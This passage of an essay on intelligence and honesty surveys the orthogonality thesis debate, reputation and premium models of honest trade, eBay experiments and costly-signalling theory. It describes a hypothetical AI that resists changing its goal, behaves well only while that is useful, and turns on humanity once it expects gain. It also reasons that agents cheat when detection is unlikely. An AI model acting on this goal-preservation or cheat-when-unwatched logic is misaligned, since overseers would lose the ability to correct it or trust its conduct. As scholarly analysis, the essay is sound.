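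This is a good objection to anyone who treats possibility as evidence of likelihood, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to stop wanting paperclips. An AI that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, while wanting paperclips need not make any of its predictions worse.

Bentham's Bulldog would reply that a sufficiently rational mind can see that some aims are not worth having, and illustrates this with Parfit's hedonist, the same example Bostrom uses to argue that a highly intelligent agent could have absurd aims. They differ mainly over whether intelligence includes good judgement about what to want.

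Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a similar ambiguity undermines the usual case for thinking that AI could wipe out humanity. They set the case out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore a risk to humanity's existence.

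They think both premises are true if read charitably. But the first is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout does not fix the argument. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. A chess program has only instrumental intelligence, and it is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by seizing other computers or killing its opponents. But an adult who can think beyond the board may also decide to let a small child win, because the point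 of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary to suppose that an AI could realise it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could not realise that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider both thoughts but might correctly reject the second. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions, so a mind is no less intelligent for being unable to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "matters more to this AI", then nothing matters more than winning to an AI that cares only about winning. If it means something else, such as "does more to reduce suffering", the AI can agree without changing what it does.

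He explains in a similar way why an intelligent agent would rarely change its final goal. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would nearly always mean fewer, so it keeps its goal.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser changes its goal because that produces the most paperclips.

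Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. It would also fail if the moral realist argument held for every sufficiently intelligent agent. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

His reply works well for an agent with one clear goal. He thinks humans are more flexible partly because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. The same may be true of AI systems that learn from human writing. If so, reflection could change their goals considerably.

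At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also considers how many sets of goals such reflection could end in. Almost any set could be an endpoint under the orthogonality thesis, but only one under the Tall Order. There might instead be a moderate number, in which case developers would need to start an AI close enough to a good one. This last possibility seems the most plausible for a system with mixed or unclear goals. Müller and Cannon could then be right that general reasoners revise their goals, but there would be no assurance that the revised goals would be good.

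### Generalising from humans to other minds

People in online forums about AI risk have argued over whether the orthogonality thesis holds among humans. Some say it does not, because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes and, in their experience, clever people are nicer. One participant suggested that, since most people are kind to somebody, unkindness must come from a belief that it makes sense or from poor self-control, and that both are probably less common among clever people. Another thought that clever people are less prone to blind faith and tribal loyalty, which would make their values more alike.

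Others reply that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds and are very similar to one another, so any pattern among them may only reflect how human brains happen to work. Bostrom illustrates the similarity with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains had the same structure, cell types and chemicals. Someone who saw the brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

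The proposed explanations for why clever people are nicer support this reply, because they assume human motives. Self-control helps a bad-tempered person who cares about others to treat them well, but it would only make someone who enjoyed hurting people more patient in doing so. If intelligence improves human conduct by helping people act on sympathy they already have, it need not improve the conduct of an agent without sympathy.

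But if humans are too alike to show that intelligence improves goals in general, they are also too alike for Armstrong's examples of kind and cruel scientists to show that it makes no difference. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, so these systems are not a random sample of possible minds, and some patterns found in humans may carry over to them.

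*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt that intelligence and values can be separated. Perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this account, evolved intelligence always comes with values, and the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes the two are completely separate.

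This is plausible for animals, but the values that come with an animal's intelligence can be bad for others, as a stoat's are for rabbits. It also applies to AI only indirectly. Bostrom expects that even an alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, because it would have evolved, whereas an AI need not care about any of them. How far evidence about humans applies to an AI depends on how much of the AI's motivation comes from humans, so researchers have to test AI systems directly.

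### What does not follow from the thesis

The orthogonality thesis by itself gives no reason to expect a capable agent to behave badly. Bostrom thinks people could deliberately build a superintelligent AI that valued human welfare, though he does not think this would be easy. Armstrong regards the thesis mainly as a warning to developers that intelligence will not guarantee good goals, so they must work to instil them.

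Pessimists need two premises besides the orthogonality thesis, and either could be false even if that thesis is true. The first is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to keep running, keep its goal and acquire more computers, so it might compete with people for resources even if it had nothing against them. The second premise is that developers are likely to give a powerful AI a goal of this kind.

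An agent with such a goal might also behave well for instrumental reasons. Bostrom accepts that people might arrange things so that promoting human welfare is an AI's best way to calculate pi. He warns that the AI would change its behaviour immediately if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits.

The same is true of the grain trader on a smaller scale. Cleverness helps a fair-minded trader find more double payments to return, and helps a dishonest one find better ways to keep them. A clever trader who cares only about profit will return the money as long as honesty is profitable.

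## The view that honesty pays because a reputation can be lost

Adam Smith thought commerce made people reliable through self-interest, which he considered as strong in the English as in the Dutch. In a lecture that the economics blog Cafe Hayek quotes in *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he argued that a dealer who makes 20 contracts in a day can't gain as much by cheating his neighbours as he would lose by looking like a cheat. He expected less honesty from people who seldom deal with one another.

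### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent can gain g by cheating now. With probability q, somebody finds out and traces the act to the agent, who then loses v in every later period because customers leave or offer worse terms. With a discount factor of δ, the loss is worth δv in the next period, δ²v in the one after that, and so on. These amounts add up to δv/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when

g ≤ q × δv/(1 − δ).

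If the grain trader could keep 100, a good name is worth 20 a period and δ is 0.9, then losing that name would cost 9 × 20 = 180. Honesty pays only if the chance of detection is at least 100/180, or about 0.56. For a richer trader whose good name is worth 200 a period, the threshold falls to 0.056. But rich traders also handle larger invoices, and if this one could keep 1,000, the threshold would return to 0.56. Greater wealth lowers the threshold only if the value of the trader's reputation grows faster than the amount the trader could keep.

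| Gain from cheating (g) | Loss in each later period (v) | Discount factor (δ) | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8 | none |

In the last row, the trader is so impatient that losing their reputation would cost only 80, so honesty would not pay even if detection were certain. The condition for honesty to pay is the same for a trader who plans to cheat in every period until somebody notices, because the gain from cheating and the risk of detection both recur.

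Intelligence can affect every part of this condition. It may make an agent more patient, which raises δ, or qualify the agent for work in which a good name is worth more, which raises v. It can also help the agent hide the act, which lowers q, and notice bigger opportunities, which raises g. Suppose an ordinary trader has the figures in the first row and a 60% chance of getting caught. Cheating would gain this trader 100 at an expected cost of 108, so honesty pays. A cleverer trader has a δ of 0.95 and a name worth 40 a period, so getting caught would cost 760, more than four times what the ordinary trader would lose if caught. But if the cleverer trader can cut the chance of detection to 10%, the expected cost is only 76, and cheating for the same gain pays.

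When there is no chance of detection (q = 0), the right-hand side is zero, so the condition gives no reason for honesty, however patient the agent is and however valuable its reputation. Hume's "sensible knave", who keeps the rules except when he can safely break them, acts on this reasoning. In practice an agent can rarely be sure of escaping detection, and even a small chance of getting caught is enough reason to return small sums. Someone who would lose 1,800 by getting caught should return anything up to 18 if the chance of discovery is at least 1%.

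### Why buyers pay extra for honesty

So far v has been a given, but competition tends to push it towards zero. If the price of a product only just covers its cost, a seller loses nothing when customers leave. Klein and Leffler (1981) modelled this problem in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers "place no value on honesty per se". They also assumed that when a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period, but even so, every firm would cheat at the competitive price. Customers would foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they could check before buying.

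A higher price can solve the problem. Each sale then earns the firm a premium above its costs, and a firm that cheats gives up all its future premiums. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. The premium also makes cheating more profitable, but a cheat collects it for only one period. At an interest rate of 5%, a large enough premium will keep a firm honest unless cheating would let it increase its output by more than 20 times. Money itself, which costs almost nothing to produce, is an exception, and Klein and Leffler think this is one reason governments supply it.

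Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also argues that good products must sell for more than they cost. Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, contains a simple derivation of how much more. Suppose a good product costs 100 to make, the worst legal version costs 60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. A seller with a good name can sell the bad version at the full price p for one period and then close, earning p − 60. A seller who keeps making the good version earns p − 100 in every period, starting now, which is worth 11 × (p − 100). The two are equal when p is 104, so the smallest premium that keeps the seller honest is 4. In general, if c is the cost of the good version, c₀ the cost of the bad one and r the interest rate,

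p = c + r(c − c₀).

If detection is certain, the honesty condition compares the 40 that cheating saves now with the loss of 4 in every later period. At 10% interest, that loss is also worth 40 today.

Shapiro shows that a lower chance of buyers noticing poor quality has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If they noticed the bad version only half the time, the premium would have to be 8, and if they noticed it one time in ten, it would have to be 40. Frequent purchases lower the premium, because less interest builds up between sales. This fits Smith's remark about 20 contracts a day. Klein and Leffler suggest that it also helps explain franchise chains, where a customer's experience at one branch affects what they expect from the others.

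Honest sellers do not end up richer than anyone else in Shapiro's model. A newcomer has no reputation yet, so buyers will pay only 60 for its first good product. It loses 40 on that sale, and the premiums it earns later are worth exactly 40. An established seller would be foolish to start cheating, but only because it has already paid for its reputation with that first loss.

Klein and Leffler think firms may also pay for a reputation by buying things they could not resell, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These purchases work like collateral, since they lose their value if customers leave. Customers who see them can infer that the firm expects to stay in business, which makes this part of the theory similar to accounts of costly signals. Klein and Leffler also argue that people pay more for assurance when mistakes matter more, and note that unbranded products had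 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. This fits their theory, but parents might also choose a familiar brand out of caution, without thinking about what its maker has to lose.

### A test with postcards on eBay

The premium models imply that buyers will pay more to a seller with a good name. Early studies of the auction site eBay often found this, but they compared different sellers, and experienced sellers may also write better descriptions or have better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had a feedback score above 2,000, with only one negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established identity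 and the other under one of seven new identities with no history. He listed the two lots two weeks apart so that bidders would not notice the experiment, and gave every buyer the same service.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established identity and 56% under the new ones. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. Some of the premium may also have come from buyers' own experience with Swanson, because known former customers accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established identity's listings and only 11% on the new identities' listings.

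Whether an 8.1% premium is enough to keep a seller honest depends on how easily the seller could lose it. A seller who takes a buyer's money and sends nothing gains at most the price of the lot, about as much as the premium on 13 later sales. Swanson typically listed dozens of items a week, so if one fraud would have destroyed his reputation, the premium was easily large enough. But buyers paid it even though he already had one negative rating, so an established seller can probably survive an occasional complaint. Resnick and colleagues could not say whether the premium was enough to offset the temptation to cheat, partly because they did not know how often a seller could cheat before ruining a strong reputation.

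They also gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings and compared them with new identities that had none. Across 35 matched pairs, the negative ratings had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect that most bidders looked at the overall score without clicking through to the details.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. Sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Further negative ratings then arrived 25% faster than the first one had. In a working-paper version, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which sellers make less effort once their reputation has fallen. The honesty condition would predict this, because a seller with a damaged reputation has less to lose. But this was not an experiment, and sellers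 who were already becoming careless might have lost sales and received complaints anyway.

### The last period

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative feedback than usual just before they left eBay. Some may have been struggling, but others may have realised that they no longer needed their reputations. In its last period an agent has no future to lose, so v no longer matters and any gain is enough reason to cheat. An eBay seller could also come back under a new identity, which made an old reputation less worth protecting.

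The problem spreads backwards, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers know when a firm will close, they will not pay for high quality in its last period, and therefore not in any earlier one, and no premium is large enough to prevent this. The argument requires a date by which everyone knows the firm will have closed. If customers know only that it will close some day, a premium can still keep it honest for most of its life. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves a related result, that cooperation becomes possible again if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge.

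Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that uncertainty about an agent's type can preserve a reputation even when the end date is known. They discuss the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. Fighting a competitor with low prices costs the store more than letting it in, but it might scare off the others. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the store won't fight there. Fighting in the town before it therefore can't scare off the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. The store never fights and every competitor enters, though most people would expect it to fight early.

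Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose a competitor gains ½ if the store gives way and loses ½ if it fights. The competitor will risk entering only if it thinks the store is at least 50% likely to give way. If the store then fights, competitors using Bayes' rule will at least double their estimate of the chance that it enjoys fighting. An estimate that starts at one in 1,000 can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty, so at most about ten competitors will take the risk, however many towns there are. Giving way once would show that the store doesn't enjoy fighting, and the remaining competitors would all enter. So with more than ten towns to go, even a store that hates fighting would fight any competitor that entered, and competitors stay out because they expect this.

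A reputation for honesty can work in the same way. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose there is a small chance that one player always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. If that player is purely self-interested, defecting would reveal this and end the cooperation, so the player imitates tit-for-tat until near the end. The number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length, so the players cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in an experiment and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

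Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputations unusually fragile, since the store loses its reputation if it gives way even once. Swanson's reputation, by contrast, survived a negative rating. Kreps and Wilson also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by adding the right small doubt, and game theory does not identify which doubts people really have.

As long as customers think the grain trader might simply be fair, a selfish trader has a reason to return overpayments for years, even with a fixed retirement date. If customers were certain that no trader was ever fair, a selfish trader would have no such reputation to protect, and cooperation would unravel again. So in these models a selfish agent's honesty depends on other people believing that some agents are honest for better reasons. Fair and selfish traders would have the same record for most of their careers, and would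 start to behave differently only as retirement approached.

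## Honesty and restraint as costly signals

A selfish trader can imitate a fair one for years because each returned overpayment costs little, so customers learn almost nothing about the trader's motives from a good record. Signalling theory deals with acts that require too great a sacrifice to imitate. If only agents with some hidden quality can make that sacrifice, anyone who sees the act can infer the quality.

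Signalling and reputation can each give a selfish trader a reason to return money, and people often confuse the two. A reputation is something the trader can lose, which is a reason to be honest tomorrow as well as today. A signal reveals something that is already true of the trader, such as being rich, and that would still be true if the trader robbed the next customer. Signalling can work between strangers who will never meet again. But once everyone knows that the trader is rich, they learn nothing from another returned payment, and a trader who was only signalling has no further reason to return one.

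### From job applicants to peacocks

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea of costly signals in a 1973 model of hiring. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical history of signalling theory in biology, discusses his model. Employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can see whether applicants have degrees. Spence assumed that studying costs able people less, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay graduates 30,000 more over a career, and a degree costs an able person 20,000 and a less able person 50,000. Only able people will then get degrees, so employers can use degrees to identify them, even if nobody learns anything useful at university. If a degree cost everyone 20,000, everyone would get one, and degrees wouldn't help employers identify able applicants.

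In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that peacocks have extravagant plumage because it is a burden. A male that survives with such a handicap must be strong, so peahens can rely on the plumage as a sign of quality. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and came to believe it explained all honest communication between animals.

Many biologists rejected the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. In Grafen's model, males know their own condition and choose how much to display, and the same display reduces a weak male's chances of survival more than a strong male's. Strong males therefore display more, and females judge males' condition correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and John Maynard Smith, a prominent sceptic, publicly apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society.

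### The separating condition

Let B be the benefit of winning other people's trust, c<sub>H</sub> the cost of the signal to agents who have the hidden quality, and c<sub>L</sub> its cost to agents who lack it. The signal separates the two types when

c<sub>H</sub> < B < c<sub>L</sub>.

The first inequality makes the signal worth sending for those who have the quality, and the second makes it not worth copying for those who lack it. The hiring example satisfies both, since 20,000 < 30,000 < 50,000.

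Wealth can separate agents in this way because a given sum matters less to a rich person. Economists often model the value of money to a person, or utility, as the natural logarithm of the person's wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same utility, about 0.69. A trader with 100,000 who gives up 1,000 loses ln(100,000/99,000), or about 0.01, in utility, while a trader with 2,000 loses ln(2,000/1,000), or about 0.69. If customers' trust is worth 0.1 in utility to each trader, the rich trader will return an overpayment of 1,000 and the poor trader will keep it.

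With these figures, the poor trader would return any sum up to 190 and the rich trader any sum up to about 9,500. Customers can therefore tell the two apart only when the sum is between those limits.

This example assumes that trust is worth the same to both traders. That is reasonable if the reward is friendship, but the rich trader will value extra business less. Wealth can still affect who returns the money if the reward comes later. Suppose one trader has 100,000 to spend in each of two years and the other has 2,000, neither can save or borrow, and a trader who returns 1,000 this year earns extra income next year. The rich trader will return the money if the extra income is more than about 1,010, but the poor trader needs more than 2,000. With a reward of 1,500, only the rich trader would return it. If the poor trader could borrow cheaply against the reward, both would return the money,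 and customers could not tell from this who was rich.

### Whether honest signals have to be wasteful

Penn and Számadó argue that the handicap principle is wrong and that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. Zahavi thought that signals are honest because they are costly, and even wasteful, but in Grafen's model a strong male wastes nothing. He invests in display until investing more would harm his survival more than it helped him attract mates. Weak males don't copy him because the harm to their survival would outweigh the mates they gained. Later models showed that honest signals can cost their senders nothing, and that a signal can stay honest even if it costs everyone the same, because high-quality senders gain more from it.

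The separating condition allows for free signals, because c<sub>H</sub> can be zero or negative. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) cites an experiment with human participants that supports this. Participants signalled honestly whenever the trade-off between the costs and benefits of signalling was better for high-quality senders than for low-quality ones. This held whether the honest signal cost them something, was free or paid them.

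This criticism damages Zahavi's principle but leaves the condition intact. It also affects how an observer should interpret a sacrifice. To learn anything from the 1,000 that honesty cost the trader, an observer needs to know how much worse the bargain would have been for a trader without the quality in question. In *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, István Zachar similarly recommends asking what a particular person would have to give up to fake the signal.

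Számadó and colleagues expect deception where this difference disappears. A harmless butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a poisonous species if it can produce the pattern just as easily. Animals close to death sometimes display more than their condition warrants because they have little future survival to protect, though not every study finds this. Signals, like reputations, can therefore become less reliable when an agent is nearing its last period.

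### Generosity as an advertisement

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, used signalling to explain why people help a whole group when nobody is bound to repay them. They model a one-round game in a group of roughly 10 to 100 people, each of whom can give something up to benefit all the others, for example by sharing a catch. With only one round, a selfish person with nothing to advertise would give nothing. But everyone wants a high-quality ally or mate, and they can't observe quality directly. High-quality people lose less by giving, so giving can signal their quality.

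Suppose a fraction p of the group is of high quality, only those people give, and everyone chooses an ally from among the givers. Each giver then attracts 1/p allies on average. If each ally is worth s to the giver, the separating condition becomes

c<sub>H</sub> < s/p < c<sub>L</sub>.

For example, let an ally be worth 1, and let giving cost a skilled hunter 2 and an unskilled one 6. If a quarter of the group is skilled, each giver attracts four allies, so a skilled hunter gains by giving and an unskilled one loses. If more than half were skilled, each giver would attract fewer than two allies, and even skilled hunters would lose by giving. If fewer than a sixth were skilled, each giver would attract more than six allies, and unskilled hunters would start giving too. So generosity works as a signal only if the quality it signals is neither too common nor too rare.

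This condition does not depend on the benefit to the rest of the group. Gintis and colleagues accept that their model applies equally well to brawling, duelling, conspicuous consumption and breaking social norms with impunity. They mention that the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest destroyed surplus goods at some competitive feasts. Signalling can explain why people perform costly acts in public, but it needs further assumptions to explain why some of those acts are kind.

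Gintis and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might signal their qualities by helping others. People may prefer allies who have already benefited them, since they lose nothing by doing so. Groups whose members signal by helping may do better than other groups. Helpful signals may also attract bigger audiences. Among the Meriam, who live on islands in the Torres Strait, young men become known as good hunters by providing turtles for feasts, and 54 of these feasts drew an average of 175 people. A hunter who wants an audience therefore has a reason to feed people even if he doesn't care whether they are hungry.

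Generosity to the group may also reveal something about how the giver treats people, since someone who is generous in public may be generous to an ally when they divide what they have gained together. But Gintis and colleagues assume this link between public and private generosity, and their model gives no reason to expect it in someone who gives only to attract allies.

### Keeping norms as a signal of patience

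In *Law and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner argued that people follow social norms largely to show that they are patient. Richard McAdams explains and criticises the theory in his review *Signaling Discount Rates* (2000). Patient people have a high discount factor, so they have more to gain from a long cooperative relationship and less reason to cheat early in it. Posner calls them "good types", but he assumes that they are just as selfish as the "bad types". In an interview with Schuler (2000), *Applying game theory to social norms*, he said that game theory sets affection and altruism aside.

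Giving presents is his simplest example. Suppose future cooperation is worth 10, which a patient person discounts to 9 and an impatient person to 7. Only the patient person would then give a gift that costs 8. Both would give a gift that costs 5 and neither would give one that costs 10, so observers couldn't use those gifts to tell who is patient.

If two people exchange gifts, each worth 8 to the other, the gifts cancel out and even an impatient person will take part. To signal patience, the exchange therefore has to waste something. For example, each might spend 10 on a gift worth only 2 to the other, which leaves both 8 worse off. Posner thinks this helps explain why people give each other ugly ties instead of cash. He applies similar reasoning to manners, voting, obeying the law and racial discrimination, which he thinks can be a signal because refusing to deal with people is costly.

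On Posner's theory, a trader who returns an overpayment shows customers that he or she values future business, which is useful to know if they would notice cheating. But McAdams points out that patience also makes people better at concealed cheating. An impatient employee grabs cash from the till and probably gets caught. An embezzler may study the security procedures for months before taking anything, which only a patient person would do. An employer who watches the till closely but can't easily check the accounts might therefore do better to hire someone less patient. This is a serious problem for Posner's theory, because the patience that honesty signals is sometimes the quality the employer should worry about.

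McAdams has several other objections. People with a low discount rate should save more, so they would be expected to signal it by publicising their savings, yet Posner thinks they signal with expensive houses and clothes. Someone who buys an expensive laptop may be signalling patience or may have been unable to resist it. People who are patient about the distant future but give in to immediate temptation can pledge money to charity months ahead and look just like donors who are always patient. The theory also implies that old people, who have less future to protect, would follow norms less, which McAdams finds improbable.

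Discrimination is another difficulty for Posner's theory. McAdams notes that richer and better educated people, who should on average be more patient, discriminate less. Mahoney, in *Norms and Signals*, also finds ethnic discrimination a puzzle for the theory.

A sense of obligation need not conflict with Posner's account. *Law, Selfishness, and Signals* (2015) argues that the feeling that norms are binding is an adaptation that makes people better at the signalling game Posner describes. On this view, a person might keep a promise purely because breaking it would be wrong, but people evolved to feel that way because looking patient is useful.

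### Altruism as a signal of intelligence

Millet and Dewitte (2007), in *Altruistic behavior as a costly signal of general intelligence*, found that unconditional altruism, or helping without requiring anything in return, was related to general intelligence. They argue that generosity is less of a sacrifice for highly intelligent people, who can give more because they can expect to regain what they give away.

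In the logarithmic example, suppose a student has only 2,000 but is confident of earning another 98,000 and can borrow against it. Giving away 1,000 then lowers the student's utility by about 0.01, the same as for someone who already has 100,000. A student with the same savings but no such expected earnings would lose 0.69.

Millet and Dewitte distinguish altruism from cooperation. The high-scoring students in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated when they could expect their partners to cooperate in return. Unconditional altruism has no such direct return, so a link between it and intelligence needs a different explanation. Signalling is one possible explanation, but the link would also exist if reasoning made people care more about others, as Singer believes, or if prosperous families brought up children who were both cleverer and more generous.

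To show that altruism works as a signal of intelligence, researchers would also need evidence that observers infer intelligence from generosity and treat generous people better as a result. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that clever people with poor prospects should be no more generous than anyone else, and that clever people in general should give less when nobody can see them.

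### What a generous act reveals

The separating condition works for any quality that makes an act less of a sacrifice. Wealth, patience and intelligence can all do that, and so can goodwill, since a trader who likes to see customers treated fairly gets some satisfaction from returning their money. An observer who sees only the returned payment can't tell which of these qualities led the trader to return it.

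Suppose that half of 100 traders are rich, half are fair, and wealth and fairness are unrelated. Fair traders return an overpayment because the money isn't theirs, while rich traders return it because being trusted is worth more to them than the money.

| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25 return it | 25 return it |
| Poor | 25 return it | 25 keep it |

Of the 75 traders who return the money, 50 are fair, so a customer who gets the money back should raise their estimate of the chance that the trader is fair from one half to two thirds. But if the customer knows that the trader is rich, the estimate should stay at one half. If the customer knows that the trader is poor, they can be certain that the trader is fair.

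Wealth and fairness are unrelated in this example, but the traders who keep the money are all both poor and unfair, so a casual observer might conclude that poor people tend to be dishonest. An observer who studied only the traders who returned the money would wrongly conclude that poor people tend to be more honest than rich people, because every poor trader in that group is fair and only half of the rich ones are.

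The same problem arises with almost any trait that people try to display. Money buys elegant clothes, which suggest good taste, and private tuition, which raises grades and so suggests talent. Spare time and self-control help in similar ways. A rich person can therefore send a better signal of nearly any good quality than a poor person who has just as much of it, and observers who forget this will overestimate how often wealth and virtue go together.

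One remedy is to judge a sacrifice relative to what the agent has. A trader with 2,000 who gives up 1,000 bears a cost of 0.69, and a trader with 100,000 would have to give up 50,000 to bear the same cost. If a rich trader returned 50,000, wealth alone would be a poor explanation for it.

But the trader might still expect a bigger reward. McAdams notes that people who plan to cheat also look for cooperative partners, because they have more to gain from them. Suppose a customer's trust is worth 5,000 in future business to an honest trader and 20,000 to a swindler who plans to empty the customer's account. If returning an overpayment costs them the same, the swindler has the stronger motive to return it. Any signal expensive enough to put off the swindler would first put off a trader interested only in honest profits. It is therefore very hard to demonstrate goodwill through any act if the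 trust it earns could make up for the loss.

### Experiments on honesty, status and trust

People sometimes tell the truth because it makes them look clever. Kurschilgen and Marcin (2019) studied this in *Communication is more than information sharing*, using an experiment with about 190 participants, as described in the Max Planck Society's *Social status beats money*. Each sender saw a multiple-choice question with four answers and recommended one to a receiver, who saw only the question and the recommendation. The receiver earned three euros for a right answer, and the sender earned three euros if the receiver got it wrong.

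Half the participants had general knowledge questions about subjects such as history, art and politics, and the other half had gossip questions about television, advertisements and celebrities. Kurschilgen and Marcin had chosen the questions so that people knew the answers to both kinds equally often, 63% of the time on average. If all the senders had been honest, about 63% of their recommendations would have been correct in both groups, but 46% were correct for general knowledge and 32% for gossip. A follow-up study confirmed that people associate general knowledge with higher social status.

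These results suggest that many senders gave up money to look cultured. If so, their honesty was a by-product of showing off what they knew, and a sender who didn't care about the receiver could have behaved the same way. The effect was limited, since even the general knowledge recommendations were correct much less often than honest ones would have been. Senders may also have felt worse about giving false answers on serious subjects. Kurschilgen and Marcin show in theory that concern for image can make advice informative, but that the same game has another equilibrium in which advice carries no information.

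Displays of wealth can reduce trust. *Showing off your status and wealth makes you seem less co-operative* (Young, 2022) describes research led by Shalena Srna in which participants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with tedious online tasks instead of money. If both players cooperated, they did 30 tasks each, and if both defected, they did 60 each. If only one cooperated, that player did 90 and the other did none. Before choosing, participants saw a cartoon figure supposedly designed by their partner, who did not exist.

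Participants cooperated 57% of the time when the figure wore a plain shirt and 45% of the time when the shirt had a luxury logo. They thought partners with logos were richer and of higher status, but more selfish and less likely to cooperate. In another of the studies, participants who wanted to join a group that valued cooperation avoided social media posts that displayed status. But such displays helped people who wanted to seem competitive.

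These findings count against Posner's suggestion that a nice car marks its owner as a good partner. Participants in the first study took the logo as a sign of wealth, as signalling theory would predict, but they did not take wealth as a sign of goodwill. The experiment measured only what people expected of partners with logos, so it is not evidence that rich people are less cooperative. It also does not imply that generosity would make a bad impression, because people who give money away show wealth without seeming to keep it all for themselves.

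### Kindness to animals

McCluskey thinks people sometimes protect animals to signal to others that they are generally cooperative, and that this became more important as people left small towns and dealt with strangers more often. Being kind to a dog improves a person's image more than being kind to an octopus, because other people are more likely to notice and because dogs can show gratitude. If McCluskey is right, how well people treat an animal depends partly on who is watching, which is unrelated to how much the animal can suffer.

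McCluskey sees no obvious forces that would lead superintelligent AI systems to use similar signals, treating humans well to show one another that they can be trusted. They might not need such signals if they could inspect each other's code or goals directly. Even if they couldn't, kindness to humans would be informative only if it were more worthwhile for a trustworthy AI than for an untrustworthy one. An AI with enormous resources could look after humans using a very small share of them, whatever it intended to do to other AIs, so the other AIs would learn little about its intentions from its kindness.

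## The view that only a settled conscience keeps agents honest in secret

Reputation and costly signals work only when there is an audience. If nobody could ever learn what the grain trader did with the second payment, neither would give the trader a reason to return it. On the fifth view, only a settled conscience would give the trader that reason. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone has such a conscience or would be wise to want one.

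### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon puts this doubt to Socrates through a story. A shepherd named Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it inwards makes him invisible. He arranges to be sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would soon be stealing from the market, which would prove that people are just only because they have to be. He adds that if someone had the ring and never misused it, other people would praise him in public but privately think him an idiot.

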